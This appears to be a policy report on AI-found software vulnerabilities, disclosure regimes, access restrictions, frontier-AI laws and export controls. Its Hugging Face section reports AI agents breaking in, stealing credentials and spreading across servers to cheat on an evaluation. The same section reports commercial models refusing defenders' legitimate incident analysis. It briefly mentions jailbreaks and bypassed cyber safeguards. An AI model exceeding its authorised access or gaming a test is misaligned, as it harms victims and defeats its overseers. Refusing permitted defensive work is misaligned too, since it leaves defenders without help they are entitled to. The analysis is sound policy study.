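An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a review board, which includes the CIA, the FBI, the NSA, and the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security. Gizmodo reports that the board has five days to discuss the flaw, or less time if attacks are already under way. Members consider how likely someone else is to exploit the flaw and how much access it would give. The White House statement reproduced by Sauter (2017), in *Document*, groups the interests at stake into defense, intelligence and police work, commerce, and relations with other countries.

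If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the maker should hear within seven business days "when possible", according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). If it votes to keep the flaw secret, it must reconsider a year later. It can also choose a middle option, such as telling certain organizations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or limiting how the government uses it.

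The VEP applies only to the government. Anthropic follows a policy it wrote itself, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026).

| | US government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Tell the software's maker | Tell the maintainer as soon as possible |
| Grounds for keeping details back | Overriding intelligence, police or security interest | Compelling security reason, or a difficult repair |
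| Who decides | A board of several agencies | Anthropic |
| Main deadline | 7 business days from a vote to disclose | 90 days to publication, or sooner if a fix comes out |
| What the public sees | An annual report | Running totals and a ledger of sealed findings |

Anthropic may give a maintainer who is making progress another 14 days. It aims for a fix within seven days if attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 30 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator.

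ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast whose guests included an adviser to Anthropic, describes Project Glasswing as an attempt at a private-sector Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The comparison is too favorable to Glasswing in one respect, because the VEP makes agencies with opposing interests argue with each other, while Anthropic decides alone. But intelligence agencies keep flaws secret so that they can use them, and Anthropic has no such motive. It delays disclosure mainly because people can't check and fix the flaws fast enough.

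Some users of Anthropic's Mythos model have a motive to keep flaws secret. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* says the agency is apparently using the restricted model for offense. When the NSA uses Mythos to find a flaw, the board that reviews it under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) may vote to keep it secret. A model that Anthropic withheld to help defenders can therefore add to a government's stock of secret flaws. Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, thinks the NSA and the military's Cyber Command need models from every American developer, since nobody knows which company will be ahead next.

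### Will somebody else find the same flaw?

Keeping a flaw secret is much safer if nobody else is likely to find it. Suppose a secret flaw is worth 10 units a year to an intelligence agency, and an enemy who found and used it would do the country 100 units of harm. Keeping the flaw secret for a year then makes sense only if the chance of an enemy doing so is below 10 percent.

The two best-known estimates of how often separate people find the same flaw differ. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 privately held exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stockpile each year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and found that two or more people had independently discovered 15 to 20 percent of them within a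 year.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different flaws. RAND's flaws came from people who had an interest in choosing ones that would stay hidden. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to software makers, often in popular products that many researchers were searching at once. Both estimates probably miss some rediscoveries, because a spy or criminal who finds a flaw doesn't announce it.

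The table applies these rates, and a higher hypothetical one, to a stockpile of 1,000 flaws, assuming the risk stays constant through the year.

| Yearly rate of rediscovery | Found by others within 90 days | Found by others within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 14 | 57 |
| 20% (upper figure from Herr and colleagues) | 54 | 200 |
| 50% (invented) | 157 | 500 |

AI probably raises the rate at which different searchers find the same flaw, because more people can search and many of them use similar models. Three teams reported the same weakness in PHP within two weeks. GLM-5.3 found the same way out of Firefox's sandbox in all six of Epoch AI's attacks. In November, Anthropic had to lower three of its published totals because many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings, according to *About this dashboard* (2026). The last two cases involve copies of the same or related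 models, so they are weaker evidence of what rival teams would find. A very thorough search also finds flaws that few others would notice, which lowers the average rate.

The rate must also depend on who has a capable model. While only a few defenders had Mythos Preview, its scarcity helped keep their discoveries secret. That protection weakened once anyone could download GLM-5.3. By September, others were much more likely to find a flaw that Anthropic had found in April and still hadn't reported.

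Faster discovery of software flaws makes the ones governments already keep secret less valuable. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, expects it to use up flaws that agencies depend on. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) predicts that intelligence agencies will lose access to some targets as companies patch, and will use AI to find replacements. An agency that can replace a flaw within days has less reason to keep one secret for years, so the board of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) should vote for disclosure more often.

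The board would need a faster procedure too. If it spent five days on each of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic has reported, one after another, the reviews would take about 70 years. Healey and Daniel also think the process must change to handle the coming flood of flaws.

### Who got access

Anthropic first gave access to organizations whose software many others depend on. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing*, a Lawfare article, that this first group consisted largely of big American firms. OpenAI gives more capable versions of its models to defenders who prove who they are and qualify, an approach that Ee and Kraprayoon say it calls "controlled acceleration". A security consultant who works for small hospitals could pass OpenAI's test but would not have been on Anthropic's original list.

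In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, which uses its models to find flaws and propose patches. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, lists more than 20 partners. Some of them, including Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were also in Glasswing. Other organizations had to request a scan or contact OpenAI's sales team.

The two schemes have since grown more alike. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, after the model found two zero-days during testing, and *Policy Pulse* reported that the company was letting fewer people test its next model. A month later, Anthropic opened more of its verification program to security professionals. Both companies now give many defenders a limited version and a few the full capability.

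Anthropic gave access only to the defenders it chose, which excluded most of them. This could also cause legal trouble, because the chosen companies compete with companies that were left out. *Policy Pulse* reports that ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, asked whether such selective access might break American antitrust law.

The American government has restricted access more directly. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the June order against Anthropic's newest models followed reports that somebody had bypassed the cyber safeguards on one of them, Fable 5. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until it could vouch for the model's safeguards.

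Governments outside the United States have had much less say. Britain's AI Security Institute received two versions of Mythos Preview, but it used them to measure the model's abilities, not to let British hospitals search their own systems. Glasswing later reached organizations in more than 15 countries, and OpenAI has proposed extending its program to democratic allies over time. The June order showed how quickly the US government can end such access. Most other countries must rely mainly on the fixes that participating companies publish.

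### Investigating a break-in with a model that refuses

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack started with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's processing system to run code. The agents then stole credentials and spread through several groups of the company's servers over a weekend. OpenAI later said that its own models had carried out the attack while looking for secret information to help them cheat on an evaluation.

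Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring system detected the break-in. Staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. They wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the timeline and list every credential the agents had touched. This required submitting the attacker's real commands and exploits, and the safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

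The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, so the stolen credentials and the attacker's data never left the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, used the episode to argue that American developers shouldn't limit models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also claimed Moonshot's Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that American models refused to work on. Hugging Face wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but advised defenders to have a model they can run themselves tested and ready before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said in Forlini's article that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack.

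The episode is good evidence that filters can obstruct defenders, but it has little to do with withholding a model. Hugging Face could already use the models that refused. It needed help reading a log, which GLM-5.2 could do well enough, and did not need the exploit-writing skill that worried Anthropic. Verified access might have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had arranged it in advance, but the data would still have gone to an outside provider. A small firm might not have been able to copy Hugging Face's solution, because running a model that size takes expensive hardware and people who know how to use it.

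### Does restriction burden defenders more?

Jaya Baloo thinks cases like this are typical. In her interview with Help Net Security, she argues that people who write access policies wrongly assume attackers and defenders start from similar positions. Defenders are short of time, staff and tools and have to follow procurement rules and budgets, while attackers have more options and fewer such constraints. A rule that limits a model therefore restricts defenders, who obey it, more than attackers, who look for another tool. Small companies and public bodies lose most, because AI could have made up for the specialists they can't hire.

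She advises security chiefs to assume that attackers already have capable models, and warns them about depending on a handful of AI companies that could cut off their access. For policymakers, she offers the VEP as an example, because it had officials consider whether society gained more from disclosing a flaw or keeping it secret, rather than only whether the flaw was dangerous.

The VEP example supports her argument less than it seems to. When the government discloses a flaw, the maker can repair it, and the danger shrinks as users install the fix. Releasing a model repairs nothing by itself, and it gives both attackers and defenders a way to find many more flaws. The VEP is a better argument for quickly reporting flaws that have already been found.

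Baloo's firm, Aisle, also has its own store of vulnerability knowledge, which gives her direct experience of the problem. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* credits Aisle with about 26 publicly recorded flaws found by AI from January to April, close to Anthropic's 31.

Her point about rules is strongest for filters on models that are already on sale. It is weaker for Mythos Preview, because most attackers couldn't easily find an equally good tool until GLM-5.3 appeared. Attackers can ignore safeguards in theory, but getting around them takes work. *Policy Pulse* describes a jailbreak of a leading model that took an expert six hours. That much work might stop an amateur, though it would only inconvenience a skilled group.

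Wider access would help the defenders Baloo has in mind, but it would also give criminals more accounts to steal and more chances to pose as defenders. In May, Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using a frontier model to find a zero-day and build an exploit for it. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that the flaw, unknown to defenders before the attack, let the criminal bypass two-factor authentication. More accounts would also make it harder to detect distillation, in which rival developers train their own models on a restricted model's answers.

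Anthropic can close an account that a contractor has exposed, but nobody can take back knowledge of a flaw once an attacker has it. Each new organization that searches other people's code also builds up a collection of flaws that somebody has to protect. So the case for admitting more users is strongest when they search their own systems, because they can fix the flaws they find without telling anyone else.

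### Turning access into repairs

Ee and Kraprayoon think the debate over who gets access to a model overlooks most of what needs to be done. In 2025 they proposed "differential access", which means shaping access to AI to give defenders the largest possible lead over attackers. Restricting a model creates some of that lead, which defenders then have to use before open models catch up. Ee and Kraprayoon expected that to take about eight months. They accept that restriction has drawbacks, including slower access to useful products and less chance for outsiders to check a developer's claims.

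They want governments to start by deciding who needs help first. Governments could choose companies with the widest reach, such as cloud providers, whose customers would all benefit at once. Or they could choose the places where an attack would do the most harm, such as water and power systems. Developers and security firms would then turn the models into tools that suit those places, and test them on simulated copies of the equipment. Finally, engineers would go to organizations that can't install the tools themselves.

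An American health research agency is already trying something similar through its UPGRADE program, which is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching security flaws in hospital systems. One team is building a simulated hospital to test the tools. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also argues that access needs to come with a way to prioritize and fix flaws.

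Organizations that patch slowly would probably gain more from this than from access to a better model. Even Microsoft couldn't fix SharePoint bugs as fast as Mythos Preview found them, so a water company with two IT staff is unlikely to do better. The plan's weakness is that governments would need time to choose the recipients, pay for the tools and train the engineers, and GLM-5.3 arrived less than three months after Ee and Kraprayoon's article.

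### Deadlines, oversight and money

A disclosure deadline works well when a software maker could fix a flaw but would rather not, but it works badly when the maker is a volunteer with 50 other reports to read. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22, and in November it knew of 629 fixes. Even if all those fixes were for flaws reported by May 22, about 970 of the flaws, some of them duplicates, still had no known fix after more than five months. Publishing every flaw after 90 days would have given attackers hundreds they could use.

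A limit on the time between confirming a flaw and telling the software's maintainer might be more useful. Anthropic's 90 days appear to start when it sends a report, so they put no pressure on it to send one. Maintainers who don't want more reports could still ask for a slower pace, but they would know more were coming.

Anthropic also generally waits 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details. The delay protects users less than it once did, because Mythos Preview turned one Firefox fix into an exploit in under an hour without those details.

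Outsiders can check a little of what Anthropic holds. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash in a public ledger. The hash is a code calculated from the full description of the flaw, and changing a single letter would produce a different code. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. But the ledger doesn't show flaws that Anthropic left out. In November it had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 possible flaws. Its dates come from Anthropic's own records, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic told anyone besides the maintainer.

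An independent auditor could fill that gap without seeing how any flaw works. It would need to know how serious each flaw is, how long Anthropic has had it, and who has heard about it. Keeping technical details out of the audit would avoid creating a second copy that someone could steal.

The American government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that companies can send flaws found by AI to Gold Eagle, which checks them, removes duplicates, and passes them on to software makers through a system run by Carnegie Mellon University. If officials published how many duplicates came from different companies, researchers could estimate much more accurately how often AI users find the same flaw.

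Gold Eagle provides only limited oversight because participation is voluntary. The Department of War, which includes the NSA, helps manage it, so a company that reports a flaw to get it fixed may reasonably want a promise that nobody will exploit it first. If many companies take part, Gold Eagle will become a very attractive target for attackers.

Funding for small defenders raises fewer of these problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised free or subsidized use of their models, but that doesn't pay anyone to read the results. Baloo mentions that curl's maintainer announced a month's break from reviewing reports to return to developing the program. A paid reviewer would help a project like that more than another scan. A small hospital might get more from a security provider that already looks after hundreds of similar clients and can install fixes for them.

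## How frontier AI laws treat cyberattack harm

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview by choice. California already had a law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, but it did not require developers to withhold any of them. New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same definition of the dangers developers must manage. In all three states, a cyberattack meets the definition only if a model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack that a criminal directs himself, using an exploit a model wrote, falls outside the definition, although it is close to the danger that worried Anthropic.

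Two earlier measures were stricter. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, but a much milder one replaced it three months later. The European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice, backed by binding duties in its AI Act.

### What each text requires

SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill, which focuses on a list of "critical harms". One of these is mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from one or more cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The harm counts only if the model conducted the attack or provided "precise instructions" for it, and "caused or materially enabled"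 the harm.

An earlier draft used a different causal test, which covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to a 2024 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. This test is nearly the same as uplift, the first premise of the restriction argument. The later wording is probably easier to satisfy, because a model can materially enable an attack that skilled criminals might have carried out without it.

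The bill would have required developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and would have barred release if the risk was unreasonable. It would also have required a yearly outside audit and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a law about disclosure, reporting and transparency. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* says the deadline for these reports is 15 days, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent. A California Legislature bill analysis shows that late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to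 $1 million.

New York followed a similar path. The first version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek a court order, or penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amended text on March 27, 2026. The replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not include that ban on deployment. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

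Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws but adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the other two states have no equivalent. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, so a developer could pass even if its model is very good at writing exploits.

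In EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the European Code's safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. But the duties behind that chapter are binding on developers of the most advanced models. CSET lists them as evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the Code singles out four kinds of risk, including cyber offense.

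| Text | Harm threshold | Cyberattacks covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for | Safety protocol, testing, audit, 72-hour incident reports, bar on releases with unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion | Attacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight | Published framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days |
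| RAISE as amended (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Published framework, report on each new model, 72-hour incident reports, registration |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit |
| EU Code | No fixed number | Cyber offense as a category of risk | Risk assessment, report to regulators before release, incident reports within 2 or 5 days |

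The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the training cost, and reserve most of their duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds measure size, so a model just below the compute threshold may still write exploits well. The first version of New York's law also covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended version has no separate rule for distilled models.

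### Expert help with a weapon, but not with an exploit

SB 53 sets a different test for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk can arise from a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyberattack counts only when the model engages in it "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". New York and Illinois use the same words.

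If the potential harm is large enough, all three laws treat a model's help with making a pathogen as a catastrophic risk, even when a person does the rest of the work. They don't treat its help with writing an exploit as one when a person does the rest.

The statutes don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that defenders need exploits too, so a rule about expert help with cyberattacks would cover a lot of ordinary security work. Another is that legislators considered biological help more dangerous. Whether they were right depends on the evidence about biological uplift. But neither reason makes a human-directed attack less harmful to its victims.

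Much of the evidence for withholding models falls within the gap. For example, the exploits that models wrote for Firefox and adapted for PHP servers are worrying mainly because a person could use them.

The clause covers a real danger. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July seem to fit its description of an attack without meaningful oversight, although nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. Because the definition concerns foreseeable risk, an attack that does little harm can still be evidence that a developer should plan for a worse one.

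Many attacks will be in between. Vapor Panda's agents could run more than 1,500 commands an hour while a human operator directed the work. If the operator gave one instruction every ten minutes, the agents would run about 250 commands between instructions. A state could argue that nobody can meaningfully supervise 250 commands at a time, and the developer could reply that a person chose the targets and the goal. Neither the New York nor the Illinois text defines "meaningful" or specifies whose oversight matters.

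As a result, the definition excludes an attack if the criminal carefully supervises the model, but may cover it if the criminal leaves the model running overnight. As models improve, criminals will have less reason to supervise them, so the laws may cover more attacks without being reworded.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. The theft of a withheld model's weights would end much of the benefit of withholding it. In New York and Illinois, such a theft is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The California bill analysis shows that legislators also narrowed SB 53 by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

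### A $600 million attack on hospitals

Suppose a criminal group uses a model to write exploits for unpublished flaws in hospital software. People choose each hospital, run each exploit and decide what to do next. The attacks cause $600 million in damage, but nobody dies or suffers a serious injury.

SB 1047 would probably have counted this. The damage exceeds $500 million, and the bill allowed damage from a series of attacks to be added together. Hospitals would qualify as critical infrastructure if losing them would have a debilitating effect on public health or safety in California, so an attack confined to hospitals elsewhere would not count if it had little effect on the state. A working exploit is very likely a "precise instruction", because it specifies exactly what the attacking computer should do. The model also materially enabled the harm, because it supplied the group's exploits.

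The developer's best defense would have been that the information was already available. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model. This exclusion would help if the model had only repeated a published exploit, but it would not help much in this example because nobody had published the flaws.

California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 exclude the attack because the damage is below $1 billion and because people directed every step. Either reason would be enough on its own, but the second matters more because it would still apply if the damage doubled or 60 patients died. The original RAISE Act would also have excluded the attack, since it set the same damage threshold and required a model to act with "no meaningful human intervention".

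The EU Code probably covers the example. Its cyber offense category concerns a model's offensive capabilities and is separate from its loss of control category, so an attack shouldn't have to be autonomous to qualify. A developer following the Code would have to consider this kind of misuse before release.

| Text | $600 million, people direct each step | $1.2 billion, people direct each step | $1.2 billion, model acts without meaningful oversight |
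|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| SB 53, amended RAISE and SB 315 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts if it is a single incident |
| EU Code | Probably counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |

It is less clear whether the developer would have to report the attack to European regulators. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a two-day reporting deadline when a model has led to "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The disruption might not meet that description if hospitals restored their systems from backups after a week. The deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

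Even in the last column of the table, the state laws are open to dispute. They require the deaths or damage to come from "a single incident", which the New York and Illinois texts don't define. If a model used the same exploit on 200 hospitals over a month, its developer could argue that these were 200 separate incidents. Those two laws also count only damage to property or loss of it, and exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares. The cost of replacing ruined equipment would count, but lost income from canceled operations might not.

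New York and Illinois exclude information that is publicly accessible in "a substantially similar form", but only from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model these laws regulate. A developer therefore couldn't use this exclusion by showing that attackers could have downloaded another model, such as GLM-5.3, that would have written the same exploit. A public fix for the vulnerability would not necessarily excuse the developer either, because turning a fix into an exploit can take a lot of skill.

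Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The NSA's reported use of Mythos for hacking would therefore be excluded if it was lawful, even if the model acted alone.

### Can anyone trace the damage to a model?

Attackers can combine several models with ordinary software, as CyberCartel did, which makes it hard to tell what any one model contributed. If attackers used this method against a hospital, each model's developer could blame the others.

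SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to that model. The developer of a closed model could do this by keeping records of its use. This is much harder with open weights, because people run the model on their own computers and can remove any identifying marks. The bill allowed for this difficulty by requiring traceability only "to the extent reasonably possible".

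The later laws depend less on tracing an attack, because a developer has to publish its framework and assess its models whether or not anyone has misused them. A model also doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm, as long as it would "materially contribute" to it. Attribution still matters when a developer decides whether to report an incident, and New York's law expressly lets large developers argue that someone else was responsible.

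This answer seems reasonable for laws that mainly require disclosure. It would be weaker for a law that made developers pay for the damage, because a court would have to decide how much of the damage to attribute to the model.

### Many small attacks can stay below the threshold

Automation could make it profitable to attack thousands of small organizations. If each victim loses $20,000, an attacker would need 25,000 victims to reach SB 1047's $500 million threshold, and more than 50,000 to pass the $1 billion threshold in the newer laws. The newer laws also require all of those losses to come from one incident.

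A high threshold keeps the laws focused on disasters. New York's legislature wrote that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and both the New York and Illinois laws leave duties under other laws in place. Prosecutors can still charge people who attack a small firm, and rules on data breaches still apply. If developers had to report every crime involving their model, regulators might receive thousands of reports about ordinary fraud.

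But this doesn't explain why the newer laws don't add up the damage from a connected series of attacks. SB 1047's wording fits AI-assisted crime better. One system can attack hundreds of organizations with the same tools, so the total damage is a better measure of what the model made possible. Legislators could restore the word "series" without lowering the threshold.

The reporting rules won't do much to measure the problem either. New York must publish its first anonymized summary of incidents in 2028 and Illinois by 2029, but neither summary has to include attacks below the threshold.

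### Are developers liable for other people's crimes?

Attackers and defenders use the same skills, so developers of coding tools have reason to fear a law that holds them responsible for what criminals do. Newsom raised a related concern when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that a large AI system would have to meet strict requirements even when it was doing something very simple (Route Fifty, *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*, 2025). The bill would have covered a large model even if almost all of its users wanted help with ordinary programming.

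SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, but it did not make them automatically liable whenever a criminal used their model. A court could consider how good a developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with protocols for similarly powerful models. The developer had a defense if the model had not materially contributed to the harm.

The possible penalties were still large. For a violation that caused harm, the state could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which would be $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing. It could also seek damages, which might have been much larger for the hospital attack. The strongest part of the objection is that a developer could make an honest judgment about what reasonable care required and learn only after an attack that a court disagreed.

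The first version of New York's law was more precise about harm inflicted by another person. A developer was responsible for such harm only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as a narrower standard than California's.

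A test like that would have been a sensible way to judge developers over human-directed cyberattacks. It would have covered whether the developer knew its model could write working exploits, and whether it monitored for misuse or verified the people who asked for exploits. But New York's first version covered cyberattacks only when a model acted without meaningful human intervention, so the test would have mattered mostly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The amended version dropped the test.

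The objection has little force against current laws. In New York and Illinois, the penalties are for failing to publish documents, making misleading statements, failing to report incidents, or breaking the developer's own framework. Illinois can also penalize a developer that skips its audit. Neither law gives victims a new right to sue, but both preserve existing rights and remedies, so a hospital could still try to sue a developer under those.

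### Which of these laws can stop a release?

None of the three state laws lets officials block a model for being too good at cyberattacks. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a release that posed an unreasonable risk, and the first version of New York's law included a similar power. If SB 1047 had been in force in April, California might have had grounds to challenge a careless release of Mythos Preview. The outcome would have depended on how convincingly the developer could show that its safeguards worked.

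New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from deploying a model before filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and a developer can meet the requirement without mentioning exploits. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees the developer owes.

A developer's own promises may be more useful. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise to withhold a model above some level of risk could become enforceable. But the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is small for a company of that size, and the developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Both laws also define a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that a promise about human-directed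 cyberattacks falls outside that definition and isn't binding.

A New York State Senate bill from May 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would go a little further. It would require regulators to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". But if the definition of catastrophic risk stayed the same, regulators would have no clear reason to cover help with exploits in those standards.

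In Europe, a developer that signs the Code must give regulators a safety report before putting a model on the market, but does not need their permission to release it. Article 93 of the AI Act provides a stronger power, letting the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model whether or not the developer has signed the Code. This could end access to a closed model within the EU, but it could stop only further official distribution of open weights.

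## Open-weight reviews and export controls

Nobody can recall open weights, so a government that wants to keep them from attackers has to act before publication, usually without knowing how much harm the model would do. The United States studied this problem in 2024 and decided to wait. In October 2026 China, whose developers now publish the strongest open models, proposed export limits.

### The 2024 decision to wait

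In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA considered that open models could help attackers write malicious software, find vulnerabilities and deceive people without the developer seeing it, and that defenders could adapt the same models to their own needs and study them closely.

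The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, the risk that publishing the weights adds beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. If an attacker could get the same help from a paid chatbot, publication adds little risk. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

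Marginal risk is a sensible test, but the result depends on the baseline. Mythos Preview existed in April 2026, but hardly any attacker could use it, so it shouldn't be part of the baseline for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, another open model of the same strength would add very little risk. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a large total increase. If five open models in a row each raise an attacker's chance of building an exploit by 4 percentage points, each one looks harmless, but together they add 20 points.

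Some of the NTIA's premises are out of date. In 2024 there was little evidence that an open model could do advanced offensive work, but Epoch AI has since used one to break into six releases of Firefox. There is still little evidence that this ability has caused damage, so the NTIA's caution about harm holds up better than its assessment of what open models can do.

Open models still trail closed ones, so a government that watches closed models gets some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, but on cyber tests that warning is now only about four months. The United States has also lost much of its control over which open models are published. Llama 3.1, one of the strongest open models of its day, was released by the American company Meta a week before the NTIA's report came out. An American rule could have covered the next Llama, but it would not directly apply to new versions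 of GLM, which is developed in China.

### American export rules

In January 2025 the Biden administration published an export rule covering advanced chips and some model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the rule controlled the weights of certain closed models above a threshold of 10^26 training operations but excluded any weights that a developer had released publicly. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason for the exclusion: nobody can contain weights once they are public.

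Because the rule excluded openly published weights, a company might have needed a license to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to release them to everyone in the world. Few companies would give away an expensive model to avoid applying for a license, so this was probably a small loophole for closed developers. But the rule offered no protection against open releases, the kind that most worry people who fear cyberattacks.

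The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 without formally rescinding it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that the Commerce Department did so only on November 16, 2026, and said that nobody had ever enforced the rule.

In between, the department used export law very differently, by sending a letter to one company. Harvard Law Review's blog identifies the letter, a June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as an "is informed" notice, which tells a company that it needs a license for a particular export without the department having to write a general rule. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a second letter on June 26 exempted some trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with more safeguards. In July, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions.

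The order's legal basis is unsettled. Anthropic's weights stayed in the United States, and foreign users only sent questions and received answers. Lawfare suggests that some answers might count as controlled technology, such as information needed to build tools for a cyberattack, but that using a model remotely is probably not an export in itself. If only the dangerous answers count, the government would have a weak case for blocking all foreign users of a model whose filters work.

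The order also hurt defenders. CEPA reports that Anthropic showed the research behind the dispute to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls on Fable 5 harmed American cybersecurity.

By mid-November, American policy had returned to restricting chips. The rule that rescinded the earlier one requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the data center would give a company based in China or certain other countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule does not restrict publishing or downloading model weights.

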